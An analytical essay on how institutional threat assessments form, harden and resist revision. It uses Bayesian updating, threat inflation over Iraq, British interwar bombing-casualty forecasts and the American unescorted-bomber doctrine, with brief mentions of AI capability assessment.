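# How threat-assessment doctrines about AI capabilities form, harden and resist revision

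## What a threat-assessment doctrine is and how evidence should change it

A threat-assessment doctrine, or doctrine, is a settled institutional belief about what a rival or a technology can do, which officials use as a premise for plans, budgets or rules. Governments and armed forces have held such doctrines about bombers, ballistic missiles and surprise attack, and they now hold them about artificial intelligence. Firms that build AI systems do too, because they have to decide what their products could do in hostile hands. The judgment nearly always comes before most of the evidence. Officials can't wait for a war to find out what a new weapon does, so they make an estimate, and other people then base their work on it.

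Formation is the stage when an institution makes that first estimate, usually from a few facts, an analogy and some assumptions to fill the gaps. Hardening is the stage when the estimate becomes hard to question. An air force orders aircraft because of it, or a legislature writes it into law, and after some years many careers depend on its being true. Revision is a change in the estimate itself, rather than in the policy based on it, and may come late or never. A finance ministry can cancel a missile programme to save money without any change in the estimate of the threat. The programme can also go ahead as planned after an intelligence agency halves its count of the enemy's missiles.

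A rival's capability is what it could do, and its intention is what it has decided to do. Evidence about one often has little bearing on the other, but people arguing about threats easily switch between them. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) recounts that before 2002 most American experts thought the United States could contain Saddam Hussein. Condoleezza Rice, soon to be national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that any weapons of mass destruction Iraq acquired would be "unusable", because using them would bring the country's destruction. In 2002 and 2003 the Bush administration argued instead that Hussein would run almost any risk to harm Americans. Inspecting weapons sites could not have settled that claim, because it was about intention. A National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 (a joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies) concluded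 that Hussein was unlikely to start an unprovoked attack with weapons of mass destruction.

A military doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how to fight. Yancy (2012), in *From Methodical Battle to Shock and Awe*, a thesis by a US Air Force officer, treats it as a generalisation from experience about what will probably work, and separates it from a concept, which is an untested idea about what might work. A military doctrine usually contains a threat-assessment doctrine, because it has to assume something about the enemy and his weapons. If that assumption is wrong, the military doctrine may fail too, which is why Yancy wants the people who write it to re-examine their assumptions often.

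Threat assessment of AI has its own terms. It often concerns a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers assess a model's uplift, meaning how much more it increases a person's ability to do a harmful task than other available tools do. They also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability fixed in advance at which the developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Beliefs about China's capability and intentions underlie American export controls, which limit the sale of technology abroad and here mainly concern advanced AI chips.

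### How far evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence ought to move a belief. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, since the thing is four times as likely to be true as false. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change the odds.

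Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival is running a crash weapons programme at 80%. Her agency searches for the sites and finds none. To update her estimate, she needs to know how often such a search would miss a hidden programme and how often it would find nothing when there is no programme. Suppose these figures are 70% and 95%. (The second is below 100% because searchers sometimes mistake a fertiliser plant for a weapons site.) The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, so her odds fall from 4 to about 2.9. The empty search should therefore lower her estimate only slightly, from 80% to about 75%.

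If better collection would miss a hidden programme only 5% of the time, the ratio becomes 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05. The odds then drop to roughly 0.2 to 1, and her belief falls to about 17%. She receives the same report in both cases ("no sites found"), but how much it should change her opinion depends almost wholly on how good the search was.

Now suppose she assumes that the rival's concealment is perfect. A hidden programme would then escape every search, so the ratio is 1 / 0.95 and her belief rises slightly, to about 81%. Finding nothing now counts very slightly in favour of the programme's existence instead of against it. She has made a worst-case assumption, which means filling a gap in the evidence with the most dangerous value thought possible. Although this looks like prudence about one unknown number, it means that the only observation that could have changed her answer no longer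 can.

The assumption is sometimes reasonable, because rivals do hide things. But an analyst who picks the escape rate after the search has found nothing can protect any belief she likes. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), an article on how states misread one another's intentions, the political scientist Robert Jervis advised decision-makers to work out before events what evidence would count for and against their theories, so that they would know when to be surprised. For the analyst, this amounts to choosing the escape rate before the search.

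Weak evidence also adds up. Ten empty searches of the poorer kind would bring the analyst from 80% to about 16%, lower than one empty search of the better kind would. This holds only if the ten searches are independent, and they may well not be. If one satellite pass misses a programme because it is in a tunnel, the next pass will miss it for the same reason. And an analyst who takes the results one at a time, judging each too slight to justify a change, can still be at 80% after all ten.

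The starting point also matters. A colleague who began at 20% would be at about 16% after the single poor search, compared with her 75%. Both have followed the rule exactly, so a persistent disagreement between two camps does not show that either is ignoring the evidence.

### Why an unchanged policy may be reasonable

An estimate is only one ingredient in a decision. A simple rule is to act if

p × L > C

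where p is the probability of the threat, L the loss that action would avert and C the cost of acting. Put L at 100 and C at 5. At a belief of 75% the expected loss is 75, far above the cost, and the government should act. At 17% it is 17, still more than three times the cost, and the government should act all the same. Belief would have to fall below 5% before the policy changed. An observer who saw only the budget would find it identical before and after a search that ought to have transformed the estimate, and might wrongly conclude that nobody had been listening. An unchanged policy does not prove a closed mind.

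If C is 50, the threshold rises to 50%, and the same search settles the decision. So whether an estimate is worth arguing over at length depends on the cost of the precaution. That cost is easy to leave out. Kaufmann notes that the Bush administration exaggerated the threat from Iraq and also dismissed the likely costs of occupying the country. Both errors make the rule favour action. It is also easy to inflate the loss. If L is 10,000 and C is 5, the threshold is one in two thousand, and no ordinary search will lower belief that far.

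In this rule, caution about a terrible outcome belongs in L, not in the likelihood ratio. A planner who raises p because the consequences would be dreadful, and then multiplies p by L, counts those consequences twice. The test of an open mind is therefore whether the estimate itself (the stated probability, the range, or at least the wording) changed when better evidence came in.

### Why estimates harden

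Jervis argued that people fit incoming information to the theories they already hold, and do so more when the information is ambiguous or they are confident in the theory. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise these cards than ordinary ones, and at first often mistook them for ordinary cards. Once someone had partly confirmed a wrong guess, almost nothing could change it. But people who had correctly identified one red spade recognised later ones much faster.

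Jervis thought much of this behaviour defensible, because no theory accounts for every fact and a scientist who abandoned a good theory at the first conflicting observation would make no progress. He gave the example of the astronomer Lalande, who in 1795 saw a star out of place, crossed out the observation and so missed Neptune. Jervis declined to condemn him. He also argued that Winston Churchill was no more open-minded about Hitler than Neville Chamberlain was. Each fitted events to his own hypothesis, and Churchill's happened to be right. Jervis still judged that people err more often by keeping a belief too long than by giving it up too soon.

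If Jervis is right, contrary evidence that arrives bit by bit should do little to change a belief, because people can treat each piece as a small exception. The same evidence arriving all at once should have a fair chance of overturning the belief. Underestimates should also harden as readily as exaggerations. However, Jervis was writing about intentions, which are less clear than most capabilities, and he warned that psychologists' findings about individuals should be applied to organisations only with great care.

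The armies of 1914 show why organisations need a separate explanation. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes how Europeans came to believe that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short, at a time when rifled and repeating small arms, machine guns, barbed wire and railways were all strengthening the defence. Every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Ferdinand Foch, later a marshal of France, used arithmetic to argue that better firearms favoured the attacker. In his example, if two thousand men attack one thousand and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire ten thousand more. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and the calculation leaves out the fact that the attackers are crossing open ground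 while the defenders shoot from cover.

Van Evera says that four earlier wars had shown what the new defensive weapons could do, and that Europeans mostly failed to learn from them. Russia had fought Turkey in 1877–78 and Japan in 1904–05, Britain had fought the Boers in South Africa, and the Americans had fought their own civil war in the 1860s. But the side that had to advance eventually won all four, at great cost, so an officer could read them as evidence that determined attackers prevail. Some recognised the new firepower and found reasons to keep favouring attack. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi granted that defence was the stronger form of fighting but maintained that attack was far superior in war as a whole. That is the small exception to the rule that Jervis described. Still, armies across Europe erred in the same direction, and misperception alone would not lead us to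 expect that.

Snyder (1984), in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, explained offensive doctrine by what general staffs stood to gain from it, which was autonomy, prestige, growth and wealth. On his argument, a military doctrine may follow an army's organisational needs more closely than it follows the weapons of the day. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a comparison of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, put more weight on certainty, because an attacker can impose his own plan while a defender has to improvise against someone else's. Posen expected doctrine to change when civilians, alarmed by a foreign threat, intervened. In a later essay, summarised by Fay (2016) in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine*, he argued that officers rarely get to practise their trade realistically, and that when they do, another organisation is trying to destroy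 them. A settled doctrine holds such an organisation together and helps civilians see what resources it needs, even when the doctrine is wrong about the enemy.

An officer's career also gives him an unusual reason to want his service to grow. Van Evera points out in *Militarism* (2001), a draft chapter, that a government lawyer can join a private firm, while an officer has in effect one employer and must compete for a shrinking number of posts as he rises. A service should therefore exaggerate threats that would bring it money and play down those that would bring money to a rival service. Van Evera collects cases that fit this pattern. Japan's army between the wars preferred to confront the Soviet Union, while its navy preferred a southward advance that risked war with the United States. In the late 1950s US Air Force intelligence believed in a larger "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead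 in long-range missiles, than Army or Navy intelligence did. Such comparisons are the best evidence for the theory, because services with access to much the same facts reached different conclusions that each suited their own interests. Van Evera does not find a general appetite for war among officers, however, and he counts only Wilhelmine Germany and imperial Japan as full-blown cases of militarism.

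Self-interest is not necessary, though. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden asked why American planners spent decades calculating the damage from nuclear weapons by blast alone, when fires from large weapons would destroy a wider area. She attributed this to what she called organisational frames, an institution's habits of deciding what counts as a problem and what is worth measuring. Air Force planners had learned to think about blast in the Second World War, when they meant to destroy particular buildings. They regarded fire damage as too unpredictable to calculate, so they funded little research on it, and it stayed unpredictable. We should not expect to see officials with such a frame rejecting contrary evidence, because nobody will have collected any. In the terms of the worked example, the agency has never funded the better search and does not notice that it is relying on the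 poor one.

Frames can also differ within one government. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that political leaders and intelligence agencies look at different signs of an adversary's intentions, and that leaders rely on their own theories and expectations. If so, an agency may revise its estimate while the leader it serves sees no reason to change their view.

Domestic politics supplies a further explanation, threat inflation, which means presenting a threat as greater than the available evidence supports. Kaufmann gives four marks by which to tell it from ordinary caution:

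- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a run of worst-case answers to questions that have little to do with one another;
- double standards in judging intelligence, to the benefit of the worst case;
- circular reasoning.

His example of circular reasoning is the argument that Hussein's hostile intentions showed that he had the weapons, while the weapons showed his hostile intentions. This counts one assumption as two pieces of evidence. The run of worst cases is telling because, if each of four unrelated questions had a one-in-three chance of the worst answer, all four would come out worst only about one time in eighty.

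Kaufmann gives several reasons why open debate failed to correct the claims. Officials could redefine the issue, from containing a regional aggressor to preventing a terrorist attack on America. They controlled the intelligence and chose what to publish, and the presidency carried an authority that outside critics lacked. The press, independent experts and the opposition did not offset these advantages, and the shock of September 11 may have lowered everyone's scepticism. He thinks all of these except the shock are permanent features of American politics. In such a case, one would expect the contrary assessment to exist already inside the government, unpublicised, and revision to wait until the policy's harm is clear. A Cato Institute chapter on American threat inflation traces the problem to interest groups, which form around a danger and benefit from the response to it. On that account,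 fears outlast the dangers that caused them, and reactions to new threats are slow because no interest groups have formed around them yet.

The Iraq case supports Kaufmann's argument less strongly than he claims. He held that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies, but a presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. Ronald Krebs disputed Kaufmann's explanation of the public debate in their published exchange, *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005). Kaufmann himself allows that one can predict little from a single case.

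### Armed forces that adapt, and errors that nobody can prevent

Several studies have found that armed forces can change their doctrine, despite the sources of resistance described above. Stephen Rosen studied major innovations, in which a main combat arm changes how it operates and how it relates to the other arms, and gives up or downgrades traditional missions. He found that armed forces do manage this in peacetime, chiefly when respected senior officers open a path to promotion for younger ones who practise the new way of war. Kimberly Marten Zisk's *Engaging the Enemy* (1993) found Soviet officers who, between 1955 and 1991, followed changes in Western military doctrine closely and altered their own in response. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a RAND study for the US Army, likewise concluded that a serious outside threat gives states a strong incentive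 to innovate, and that senior champions and open career paths help them succeed. Its three cases were all successes, however, so they cannot show how often armies with the same advantages fail.

The US Army rewrote its main manual in 1976, 1982 and 1986, but at least one of those changes may not have been a response to evidence. In *The Evolution of U.S. Army Doctrine*, a thesis by a serving major, Long (1991) argues that technology, threat and strategy were much the same when the Army replaced its 1976 doctrine, which stressed defence and attrition, with the offensive doctrine of 1982. On his reading, the Army went back to what its officers preferred as soon as circumstances allowed. If he is right, frequent revision can be as poor a sign of attention to evidence as no revision.

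Richard Betts doubted that better organisation would cure the problem. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that some intelligence failure is inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent and past reforms decay. He attributed the major failures more to the psychology of leaders than to analysts missing relevant data, since leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Jervis had recommended the devil's advocate, a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing assessment. Betts counted devil's advocacy and deliberate worst-case analysis among the remedies that leaders have no time for or that create new problems as they solve old ones. The CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, agrees with him that a "zero defects" standard hinders useful reform.

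Betts argues persuasively that a wrong estimate doesn't prove the process was bad. Jervis made the same point, noting that when a decision is made, the view that later proves wrong may have as much evidence behind it as the right one, or more. Some failure is unavoidable, but institutions can still differ in how prone they are to it. The analyst in the worked example could never reach certainty, but someone had to decide whether to pay for a better search. That search would have lowered her estimate from 80% to 17%, while the poor one lowered it only to 75%.

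### Four questions to put to a case

The first estimate can rest on a measurement, an analogy or a worst-case assumption. Any of these can produce the same figure, stated with the same confidence, but only a measurement gives later analysts something to check.

Based on the explanations above, a doctrine may have become fixed because of the beliefs of particular people, a service's budget, things that nobody measured, or a public case for a policy already chosen. More than one of these may apply.

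To judge whether officials were right to keep a doctrine despite contrary evidence, we need to know what the evidence was and how probable it was if the doctrine was true. Evidence that was likely to appear even if the doctrine was true should have changed little, and officials who disregarded it may have been right. It also matters whether the evidence arrived in pieces or all at once, and whether it reached anyone with the power to act on it.

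In the end, the estimate, the policy, both or neither may have changed, and any change may have come from a war or a change of government rather than from the evidence.

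## British forecasts of bombing casualties, 1922–1941

Between the world wars the British government came to expect that a major war would begin with a "knock-out blow", an air attack on London heavy enough to force surrender within weeks. This belief started from the casualty figures for the German raids of 1917 and 1918, which officials could have checked. Titmuss (1950) traced the figures through the government's files in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history *Problems of Social Policy*. He found that most of what the civil departments later prepared for was based on one ratio, which the Air Staff (the Royal Air Force's planning staff) adopted in 1924.

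### Fifty casualties per ton

During the First World War, Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the British Isles, killing 1,413 people and injuring 3,407, or 16 casualties per ton. The rate was higher in London, which was more densely populated. The Air Staff calculated that aeroplane raids on the city in 1917–18 caused 52 casualties per ton in the sixteen night raids and 121 in the two day raids. It adopted a figure of 50 casualties per ton for "densely populated areas such as London", and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

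The figure of fifty casualties per ton rested on very little evidence, though it looks moderate beside the much higher figure from the day raids. *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss's next chapter, covers the night raids in detail. They caused 1,088 casualties, which the Air Staff divided by an estimated 21 tons of bombs. The official history of the air war later put the weight at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the ratio to about 45. Two raids, involving seventeen aircraft in total, caused more than 40% of the casualties. A single disaster at a printing works in Long Acre, where people were sheltering in the basement, killed 38 and injured 85.

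The total also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Guns would fire in a future war too, but there is no reason to expect the number of people hit by their shells to rise in proportion to the weight of German bombs. Excluding those 158 casualties and using the later tonnage gives a ratio of 38 casualties per ton.

A less obvious fault was the assumption that casualties per ton would stay constant however long the bombing went on. The night raids behind the ratio had averaged little more than a ton each, but planners would apply it to hundreds of tons a day for weeks. Titmuss pointed out that under such an attack Londoners would die, go to hospital or leave, so each later ton would fall among fewer people.

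### The growth of the expected tonnage

In 1922 Lord Balfour, then presiding over the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British defence planning, wrote that a continental enemy could drop 75 tons of bombs a day on London indefinitely. The heaviest German raid of the First World War had dropped three tons on the city. Later estimates mostly rose. The right-hand column below shows each tonnage multiplied by fifty.

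| Year of estimate | Expected weight of attack | Casualties a day at fifty per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day, indefinitely | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
| 1934 | up to 150 tons a day in the first few weeks | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight | 35,000 |

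The Air Staff calculated the 1937 figure from a forecast of German air strength. It expected Germany to have 2,520 front-line aircraft by April 1939, including 1,710 bombers able to drop a total of 2,250 tons a day. It called this total conservative because it made no allowance for better aircraft. The Air Staff assumed that a third of the bombers would attack France, leaving 1,500 tons a day for Britain. After deductions for British fighters and guns, counter-attacks, bad weather, forced landings and other losses, it arrived at 644 tons a day, over 70% below the starting figure.

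A critic could have challenged the 644 by disputing each deduction in turn, but another figure in the 1937 estimate could not be challenged in this way. The Air Staff made a special allowance for the German love of the "Kolossal" and suggested that the enemy might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first twenty-four hours. The Air Staff itself reckoned that the whole German bomber force could carry less than two-thirds of that in a day.

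In the same year the Committee of Imperial Defence was considering what compensation the state might owe to bombed civilians. It assumed an attack lasting sixty days, with 600,000 people killed and 1,200,000 injured. Working backwards from the multiplier gives the tonnage this implies:

1,800,000 casualties ÷ 50 per ton = 36,000 tons

36,000 tons ÷ 60 days = 600 tons a day

This is close to the Air Staff's 644. With the national ratio of sixteen per ton, the same bombs would cause 576,000 casualties, and with the day-raid ratio of 121 they would cause nearly 4.4 million. All three ratios came from the same war, yet the highest gives a forecast more than seven times the lowest. Sixteen was surely too low for central London, because it averages in bombs that fell on small towns and open country. But the planners also expected attacks on ports and provincial cities, and the Air Staff had proposed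 fifty only for densely populated areas.

### How the ratio escaped inspection

The Ministry of Health, Titmuss writes, "could not dispute these estimates with the Air Staff" and had to work out their consequences for hospitals and relief. He says that the experts who made the estimates knew how speculative they were, but that the people who had to use them came to treat them as almost inviolable. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure of fifty casualties per ton had come from. Because the Air Staff kept revising the tonnage, each forecast must have seemed newly calculated, although the casualty rate dated from 1924.

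The government would not pay for research into high-explosive and incendiary bombs, so in the mid-1930s officials knew little about their effects. They knew a good deal more about poison gas, which government scientists had studied for years. The Home Office did not set up committees on structural protection and incendiaries until 1935 and 1936. Lynn Eden described the same neglect of fire damage in American nuclear planning.

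Secrecy also prevented public scrutiny of the figure. Until after the Munich crisis of September 1938, the Cabinet forbade full disclosure of wartime plans, partly because publishing them would have meant naming the enemy. But openness alone probably wouldn't have lowered the figure. In June 1939 the private Air Raid Defence League published an estimate that 3,000 tons of bombs on congested districts would cause at least 200,000 casualties, or about 67 per ton, which was higher than the Air Staff's ratio. Public figures had encouraged such expectations for years. Stanley Baldwin, then a senior minister, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", a belief on which American air officers were building their own doctrine. In 1934 Winston Churchill predicted that bombing would drive three or four million Londoners into the open country.

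The Spanish Civil War supplied the first new casualty figures in twenty years. In March 1938, bombers dropped 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona in several raids, reportedly causing 3,000 casualties, or about 71 per ton. The Air Raid Precautions Department of the Home Office adopted a ratio of 72 per ton. A thousand of the victims had died, and the department arbitrarily divided the rest equally between badly and slightly injured. It therefore assumed that each ton would kill 24 people, badly injure 24 and slightly injure 24, and used this formula to calculate how many first-aid and rescue parties the country needed.

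About six months after it first used the new ratio, the Home Office received figures for nearly the whole of the war in Barcelona, which showed 17.2 casualties per ton over 730 tons of bombs. If that total includes the March raids, the other bombing of the city caused only about 14 per ton. A few terrible raids are likely in any long campaign, whether the average is 17 or 70, so the March reports should have changed an estimate of the average very little. The later figures were much better evidence. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the interested divisions saw them, or what anyone who did see them thought of them.

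### Beds, burials and the fear of panic

The Ministry of Health calculated from the Air Ministry's estimates that Britain would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office concluded that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass graves and lime instead. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. A committee on property damage used First World War raids to estimate the cost per ton of bombs, which was £14,250 over the whole war and £35,000 in the year to May 1918. It chose the higher figure and warned that the first three weeks of a new war might cause £550 million of damage.

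The planners were also sure that civilians would panic. This belief, too, dated from 1924, when a government committee on air-raid precautions concluded that the effect of bombing on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. Its evidence was mainly that more than 100,000 Londoners a night, and 300,000 on one occasion, had sheltered in Underground stations. But calm people also shelter during raids, so the crowds did not show whether Londoners had panicked. Other testimony was mixed. *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) cites an officer on leave in 1918 who found regularly bombed Londoners "nervy and querulous", and a woman in west London who wrote to her brother in October 1917 that she was no longer nervous and that she worried only until the children were safely downstairs.

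British officials planned for public disorder in the event of bombing. In 1931 a committee on evacuation saw its main job as preventing a disorderly flight from London, and suggested a police cordon around the city. By the winter of 1937–38 the Commissioner of Police was asking for about 17,000 regular troops, in addition to 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus and keep order at stations. In March 1939 the Ministry of Health asked the India Office to recommend someone experienced in the "management" of large masses of people for its committee on relief, and got a retired inspector-general of police.

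In 1938 eighteen psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss calculated that, on the government's figures for killed and wounded, this meant 3 to 4 million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. Any error in the forecast of wounds therefore carried over into the forecast of breakdowns, which also relied on a ratio supported by even less evidence. *Argument of Strain*, a later chapter of the history, explains that the psychiatrists had reasoned from servicemen in the First World War, and sometimes only from those whose behaviour doctors had thought abnormal. They supposed that civilians, without discipline or a regiment, would do worse and behave like frightened children. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the ministry that the civil war had brought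 no marked increase in acute psychoses or neuroses there, but his report had no visible effect.

### What the raids did

Germany began its mass attacks on London in September 1940, a year after the war started. *Arithmetic of Stress*, the chapter in which Titmuss compares the forecasts with what happened, gives most of the figures below. The London bomb tonnages and the totals of injured come from two appendices, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* and *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*.

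| | Forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest day on London | 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons, the largest German claim |
| Bombs on London | nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight | about 9,300 tons from aircraft in the whole war |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | about 60,600 in the whole war |
| Civilians injured | 1.2 million in sixty days | about 237,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |

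*The expected holocaust*, a post on the historian's website Airminded, uses British planners' final pre-war assumptions to calculate that bombing would have killed or seriously injured 168,000 people on the first day of war and over two million in two months. That is roughly a hundred times the intensity of the worst month of the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940–41.

The casualty multiplier was less accurate than the tonnage estimate. Germany dropped about 57,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom in 1940 and 1941, well over the 36,000 implied by the 1937 forecast, though over a period much longer than sixty days. At fifty casualties per ton, those bombs would have killed or injured 2.85 million people. The recorded number for Great Britain is about 184,000, or roughly three per ton. The tonnages are rough estimates, but German claims were higher and, if correct, would make the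 ratio even lower.

The figure of fifteen to twenty for large cities almost exactly matches the one the Home Office had received from Barcelona before the war. It is also fairly close to the national figure for the First World War, but only by coincidence, because the two ratios measure different things.

Precautions explain some of the shortfall. In November 1940 about four Londoners in ten were sleeping in shelters. If those shelters had given perfect protection, which none did, the forecast of fifty casualties per ton would have fallen to thirty. People leaving London would have lowered it further. Titmuss still thought the gap far too wide to explain on technical or statistical grounds alone. Germany's switch to night raids doesn't explain it either, because the Air Staff had derived its figure of fifty from night raids.

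The predicted breakdown of morale did not occur. Fewer patients with neurotic illness attended hospitals and clinics, and doctors linked only about 3% of a sample of over 28,000 clinic cases to air raids. The suicide rate among women in 1941 was a fifth below its pre-war average, although suicide usually falls in wartime, even in neutral countries. Newspapers carried similar news at the time. *Strong Nerves*, an official wireless report of February 1941, reported 25 admissions for neurosis at London's special centres in December and none after the great raid on Coventry. This was wartime publicity, so it deserves less weight than the clinic records.

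Some contemporaries thought that doctors were missing the harm. *The Psychologist* recounts that Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social research organisation Mass-Observation, claimed in 1941 that traumatised people were going to bed and staying there, and that a psychiatric registrar at Guy's Hospital was seeing more patients with unexplained physical symptoms. In a doctoral thesis, Croft (2016) found that wartime doctors did not agree on how much civilian neurosis there was, and argues that deciding which reactions were abnormal was partly a political judgment. Jones, Woolven and Wessely (2004) re-examined the medical literature in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*. They found little evidence that admissions for formal mental illness rose, but left open whether complaints such as indigestion without an ulcer had increased.

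Hidden illness of that kind is quite plausible, but it could hardly have reached three cases for every physical casualty without keeping large numbers of people from work. The Ministry of Home Security studied absence from work after raids and found that damage to houses was the only important factor. Even people who walked out of the bombed cities each night to sleep in the country lost no more working time than those who stayed, unless their homes were badly damaged.

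The planners' one large underestimate was of damage to housing, which was greater per ton of bombs than they had forecast. Each ton of high explosive on a built-up area destroyed about ten houses and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable. By June 1941 the raids had made some 2.25 million people homeless. Bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian killed. The number of homeless people surprised the authorities, who had expected deaths and hysteria and had given much less thought to people who were unhurt and calm but had nowhere to live.

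The official ratio did not fall below fifty until about 1940, sixteen years after the Air Staff adopted it. Wartime research then replaced the single multiplier with separate measurements. In an undated report, *A comparison of the numbers of casualties caused by German bombs*, Blake, Douglas and colleagues gave different casualty rates for people in the open, in houses and in Anderson shelters, the small steel shelters families put up in their gardens. The report is in the papers of a Ministry of Home Security research unit.

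### Preparing for the worst

Titmuss partly defends the planners, arguing that they had a duty to consider the worst that might happen and could not have known that Germany would wait a year. *Health for All*, a wartime account of the medical services, likewise holds that the sponsors of the emergency hospital scheme "cannot, and should not, be blamed" for the casualty estimates behind it. Airminded adds that Germany lacked the forces for a real knock-out blow in September 1939, but that a sudden massive attack on an unprepared city might have been much worse than the Blitz.

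The defence is very strong for hospitals. According to Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates, the government had plans by February of that year to find 200,000 beds within a day of an emergency and another 100,000 later. That was far short of the million or more that the forecasts required. At the 17 casualties per ton in the second set of Barcelona figures, the requirement would still have been between 340,000 and 950,000 beds, so a government that believed those figures would have wanted all 300,000 planned beds. The plans were justified over a wide range of estimates because they were a cheap precaution against a terrible loss.

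The defence works less well for the estimate itself. The Air Staff offered fifty casualties per ton as a fair assumption, and Titmuss concedes that officials sometimes came to treat statements of possibility as statements of fact. A department can prepare for seventy casualties per ton while recording that it expects twenty, but nobody kept the planning figure separate from the expected one. Preparing for one kind of disaster also drew attention away from others, such as homelessness. The government prepared for a stampede out of London, but officials had to coax families into leaving. The first official evacuation moved only 45% of the expected numbers, according to a review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950).

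Exaggerated forecasts made resisting Germany look more dangerous, but giving way also carried risks, so exaggeration was not a cautious choice in foreign policy. Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005) discusses a 1980 book by the historian Uri Bialer, who found that ministers and officials largely shared the public's fear of bombing. Bialer argued that by the time of Munich, where Britain agreed to let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia, years of warnings had limited what the government felt able to do. He thought the preoccupation with air attack had gone beyond "the bounds of rational reflections". A. J. P. Taylor had argued in 1961 that the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, acted out of concern for the rights of German speakers in Czechoslovakia, not fear of the bomber.

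Chamberlain could have been moved by both, so it is hard to say how much the casualty forecasts influenced that decision. Their influence on rearmament is easier to see. Airminded, citing Bialer's book, reports that the RAF took priority over the Army's needs, and that even the Army was to spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on the force it would send to the Continent.

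## The American doctrine of the unescorted bomber, 1931–1944

In the same years that British planners misjudged what bombs would do to a city, American air officers underestimated the danger enemy fighters posed to bombers. They came to believe that heavy bombers in close formation could cross an enemy country by day without fighter protection, destroy a few well-chosen factories and so disable its economy. This belief about their own aircraft included a threat assessment that no defender could intercept such a formation early enough, and in enough strength, to stop it. American commanders did not fully give up that assessment until 1943.

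### What the Air Corps Tactical School taught

The belief took shape at the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained the US Army's air officers and moved from Virginia to Maxwell Field in Alabama in 1931. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tactical School* (2003), Army leaders expected the school to teach the support of ground troops. Its instructors instead developed a theory of defeating an enemy by paralysing its industry.

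One of them, Donald Wilson, had worked for the railways and had noticed that the lack of a single lubricating ingredient could stop a whole system. He wondered whether other industries had similar weak points. The Air Corps then found one by chance, when a flood stopped production at a Pittsburgh plant that made a spring needed in every propeller of a certain type. Its pilots were delivering new aircraft, then taking off the propellers and sending them back to the factory so that the next aircraft could fly. Haywood Hansell, another instructor, later said that this episode set the pattern for the ideal target.

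The school's 1935 text told students to analyse an enemy's steel, transport, finance, utilities, raw materials and food supply, and find the few objectives whose loss would paralyse each system. *Lectures of the Air Corps Tactical School and American Strategic Bombing*, a published collection of this teaching, treats this causal argument as the original part of the theory. The school had no economists and no money to hire any, so the instructors studied American industry and assumed that other great powers resembled it. The Pittsburgh flood was weak support for the theory because it showed that a peacetime economy had a bottleneck, but not how quickly a country at war would find another supplier or make do without the part.

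Crews could hit a single plant only if they could see it, so the bombers had to fly by day. They would fly high to avoid anti-aircraft guns, and in formation so that each bomber's machine guns helped protect the others. The new Norden bombsight and the B-17, a four-engined bomber that first flew in 1935, made this seem feasible. Kenneth Walker, who taught the bombardment course, told his students that airmen of all nations considered a determined air attack "most difficult, if not impossible to stop".

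### The evidence of the 1930s

There was evidence for this view. When the twin-engined B-10 bomber first flew in 1932, it was faster than the Army's fighters, and the P-26 that replaced them was only slightly faster than the B-10. An umpire at exercises at Wright Field concluded that fighters could not intercept bombers, and that developing fighters was therefore inconsistent with the proper use of an air force. In 1933 Henry Arnold, who would command the wartime air forces, tested P-26s against the B-12, a close relative of the B-10, on the Pacific coast. He judged existing fighters inadequate by day and useless at night. His superior, Oscar Westover, went further and thought that bomber formations could probably carry out their missions without support.

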